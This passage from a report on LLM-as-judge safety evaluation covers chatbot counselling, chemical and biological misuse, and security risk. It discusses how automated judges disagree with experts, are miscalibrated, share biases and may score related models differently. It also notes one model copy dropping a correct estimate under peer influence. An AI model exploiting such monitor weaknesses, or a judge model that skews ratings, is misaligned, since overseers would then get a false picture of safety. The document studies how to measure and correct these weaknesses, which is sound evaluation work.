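*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with two experts on 100 conversations in which a chatbot acted as a counsellor. The judge rated severity from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (severe harm), and ratings of 2 ("minimal concern") or higher counted as harmful. The experts only said whether each conversation was harmful. The judge agreed with one expert on 86.8 percent of conversations and with the other on 80 percent, but the kappas were only 0.33 and 0.39.

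The published percentages imply these counts for the first expert, leaving out conversations on which the expert was neutral.

| | Expert: harmful | Expert: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 75 | 5 |
| Judge: not harmful | 7 | 4 |

The expert considered 82 of the 91 conversations harmful. A judge that labelled every conversation harmful would have agreed with the expert on 90 percent of them, more often than the real judge did. Of the nine that the expert considered harmless, the judge labelled five harmful. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it specifies which type of harm to look for. The test therefore provides some evidence that the judge can detect harm, but very little that it can recognise a safe reply. Testing both would require a sample with many more harmless conversations.

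### The right order on a shifted scale

A judge can also put cases in roughly the right order but give them the wrong scores. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini rate chatbots on two scales from 0 to 100. The defence score measures how well a chatbot resists repeated requests for dangerous chemical or biological knowledge, so a higher score is safer. The harm score measures how usable the dangerous content is when a chatbot complies, so a higher score is worse. Three specialists scored 50 examples for each scale without seeing the judge's scores.

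The rank correlation between the judge and the specialists was 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm. But the judge's scores averaged 23.8 points higher than the specialists' for defence and 18.4 points higher for harm. The judge therefore rated chatbots as safer than the specialists did on the defence scale, but more dangerous on the harm scale.

*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) found that language models rated risks too low compared with people. Five models and 50 people who work in IT or security read an imaginary company's answers to 18 security questions and rated each risk from 0 to 10. The models' ratings averaged 1.94 and the people's averaged 3.60, although the two sets of ratings tended to rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.81).

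The gap between the models and the people varied by question. For staff training, which the company held once a year, the models averaged 3.5 and the people 3.8. For the inventory of hardware, which the company described as comprehensive, the models averaged 1.2 and the people 3.7. Pinto and colleagues wrote mostly positive answers because real companies tend to give them. The models may have treated these answers as accurate, while people who had seen such questionnaires before were more suspicious. If so, a model might also underrate the hiring tool's risk when the provider's description is the only evidence it has.

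Pinto and colleagues conclude that models underestimate risk. This conclusion assumes the human participants were right, but an imaginary company has no true risk level to check their answers against. The participants ranged from interns to experts and disagreed widely, with an average standard deviation of 2.44 points. ChatGPT 5 averaged 2.92, close to the less senior participants' average of 3.12, while the senior participants averaged 3.87.

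### Why one constant correction fails

The simplest way to correct a shifted scale is to subtract the average gap from every score. The table shows the median gap between the judge and the specialists in the FUSE study, grouped by the specialists' verdict, and the gap that would remain after this correction.

| Specialists' verdict | Defence gap | After subtracting 23.8 | Harm gap | After subtracting 18.4 |
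|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | +3.5 | −20.3 | +31.7 | +13.3 |
| Borderline | +33.2 | +9.4 | +25.5 | +7.1 |
| Unsafe | +46.0 | +22.2 | +2.3 | −16.1 |

After the correction, the typical unsafe example would still get a defence score 22 points too high, while the typical safe one would get a score 20 points too low. On the harm scale, the judge was almost right about the most harmful content, where accuracy matters most. Subtracting 18.4 points would make that content look 16 points milder than the specialists rated it.

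Jin and colleagues say that the two scales fail in opposite directions, but the judge may just be reluctant to give low scores. On both scales, the gap between its scores and the specialists' is largest where the specialists gave low scores, which mean unsafe for defence and safe for harm.

### Mapping scores to expert ratings

A better correction replaces each of the judge's scores with the score that experts gave to similar cases. Jin and colleagues do this for harm with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls. Suppose judge scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90 correspond to expert scores of 20, 45, 35 and 80. Because the 45 and the 35 are in the wrong order, the method replaces both with their average, 40. A judge score of 60 then counts as 20, a 70 or an 80 as 40, and a 90 as 80.

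The correction has to start from the judge's rating, because a new case has no expert verdict. In the FUSE study, the defence gap also varied with the judge's verdict, averaging 17 points for examples the judge rated safe, 31 for those it rated borderline and 40 for those it rated unsafe.

The same approach works for risk levels. If the judge rated 50 cases as moderate and experts considered 8 of them grave, a new case rated moderate has about a 16 percent chance of being grave. The organisation can then apply the cost rule for setting thresholds to that figure.

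A mapping can't restore a distinction the judge failed to make. If the judge gives 80 to both a mild case and a serious one, both get the same corrected score. For the twelve chatbots that Jin and colleagues compared, the mapping turned average harm scores of 69 to 78 into 52 to 56, so the differences between chatbots shrank by almost half. A mapping also applies only to the judge, prompt and kind of case it was built for. If the provider updates the judge model, experts have to check a new sample.

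### How many expert ratings the top level needs

The judge rated only 8 of the 50 defence examples unsafe, so the 40-point gap at that level is a rough estimate. The published figures imply that the gaps had a standard deviation of about 26 points across all 50 examples. If the gaps vary as much among the unsafe examples, the 95 percent margins of error would be as follows.

| Expert-rated cases at the top level | Margin of error for the average gap |
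|---|---|
| 8 | ±22 points |
| 25 | ±11 points |
| 50 | ±7 points |
| 100 | ±5 points |

With eight cases, the true gap could be from about 18 to 62 points. About 100 cases would be enough for a useful correction, but grave cases are scarce. If 2 percent of all cases are grave, experts would have to read about 5,000 randomly chosen cases to find 100 grave ones.

The judge can reduce this work by picking out cases that look grave. Suppose the supermarket chain adds a chatbot that answers applicants' questions in 10,000 conversations a year, and 200 of them contain a gravely harmful reply. If the judge flags 80 percent of the grave conversations and 5 percent of the rest, experts have to read 650 conversations, 160 of them grave.

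The other 40 grave conversations would be among the 9,350 that the judge didn't flag. Experts would find only about two of them in a random sample of 500 unflagged conversations. That would show that the judge rarely misses grave harm, but two cases would be too few to estimate the gap for the missed cases or find out what they have in common. The chain could look for more by other means, such as checking complaints from applicants or writing cases that resemble the ones already found.

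### Repeatable ratings and shared bias

Models are most useful for repeated comparisons. When VERA-MH's judges rated the same conversations five times, each model's agreement with itself was between 0.92 and 0.98. A company could therefore run the same test after every chatbot update to see whether the replies had become worse. Scores that are consistently too high or too low matter less here, because the company needs to know the direction of the change more than the true level.

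Repeating a model's ratings can't reveal its bias, and neither can adding models that share it. All five of Pinto and colleagues' models gave lower ratings on average than the people did, so combining them would only have produced a more consistent underestimate. In the FUSE study, four of the five other models that rescored defence examples had a higher rank correlation with the original judge (0.79 to 0.85) than the specialists did (0.78). The differences are small and the samples weren't the same, but the results are consistent with models sharing tendencies that experts don't have. Letting models see each other's estimates may not help either. In *Scalable Delphi*, one copy of a model abandoned a correct estimate after seeing the others' incorrect ones.

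Other models' ratings differ so much that the result depends largely on which model is the judge. Lee and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, rate the chatbots' replies again. Its ratings of whether a reply was harmful matched the original judge's in 41 to 62 percent of cases, depending on the chatbot. Tossing a coin would give 50 percent. Lee and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to real differences between the chatbots, but those can't be the whole explanation because both judges rated the same replies.

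A judge may also score related models differently. In the FUSE study, GPT-4o mini gave answers from GPT models harm scores 7.9 points higher than the other judges did, but its scores for other companies' models were only 1.4 to 2.6 points higher. Here the bias made related models look worse, but in another test it could favour them. Bentley and colleagues advise against letting a model judge itself and suggest pooling several judges. This is sensible protection against one model's biases, but only a comparison with human scores can reveal a bias that all the models share.

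That comparison, and therefore the correction, depends partly on which people take part. The strictest of Jin and colleagues' three specialists gave an average defence score of 51, while the other two gave 62 and 63. The judge's average was 31 points above the strictest specialist's and about 20 above each of the others'. Where experts hardly agree, as with the psychiatrists who rated 360 chatbot replies, their average may not match any expert's view, so the organisation would do better to fit a separate mapping for each expert than one mapping to the average. If a case crosses the threshold under one mapping but not another, a person should decide it.
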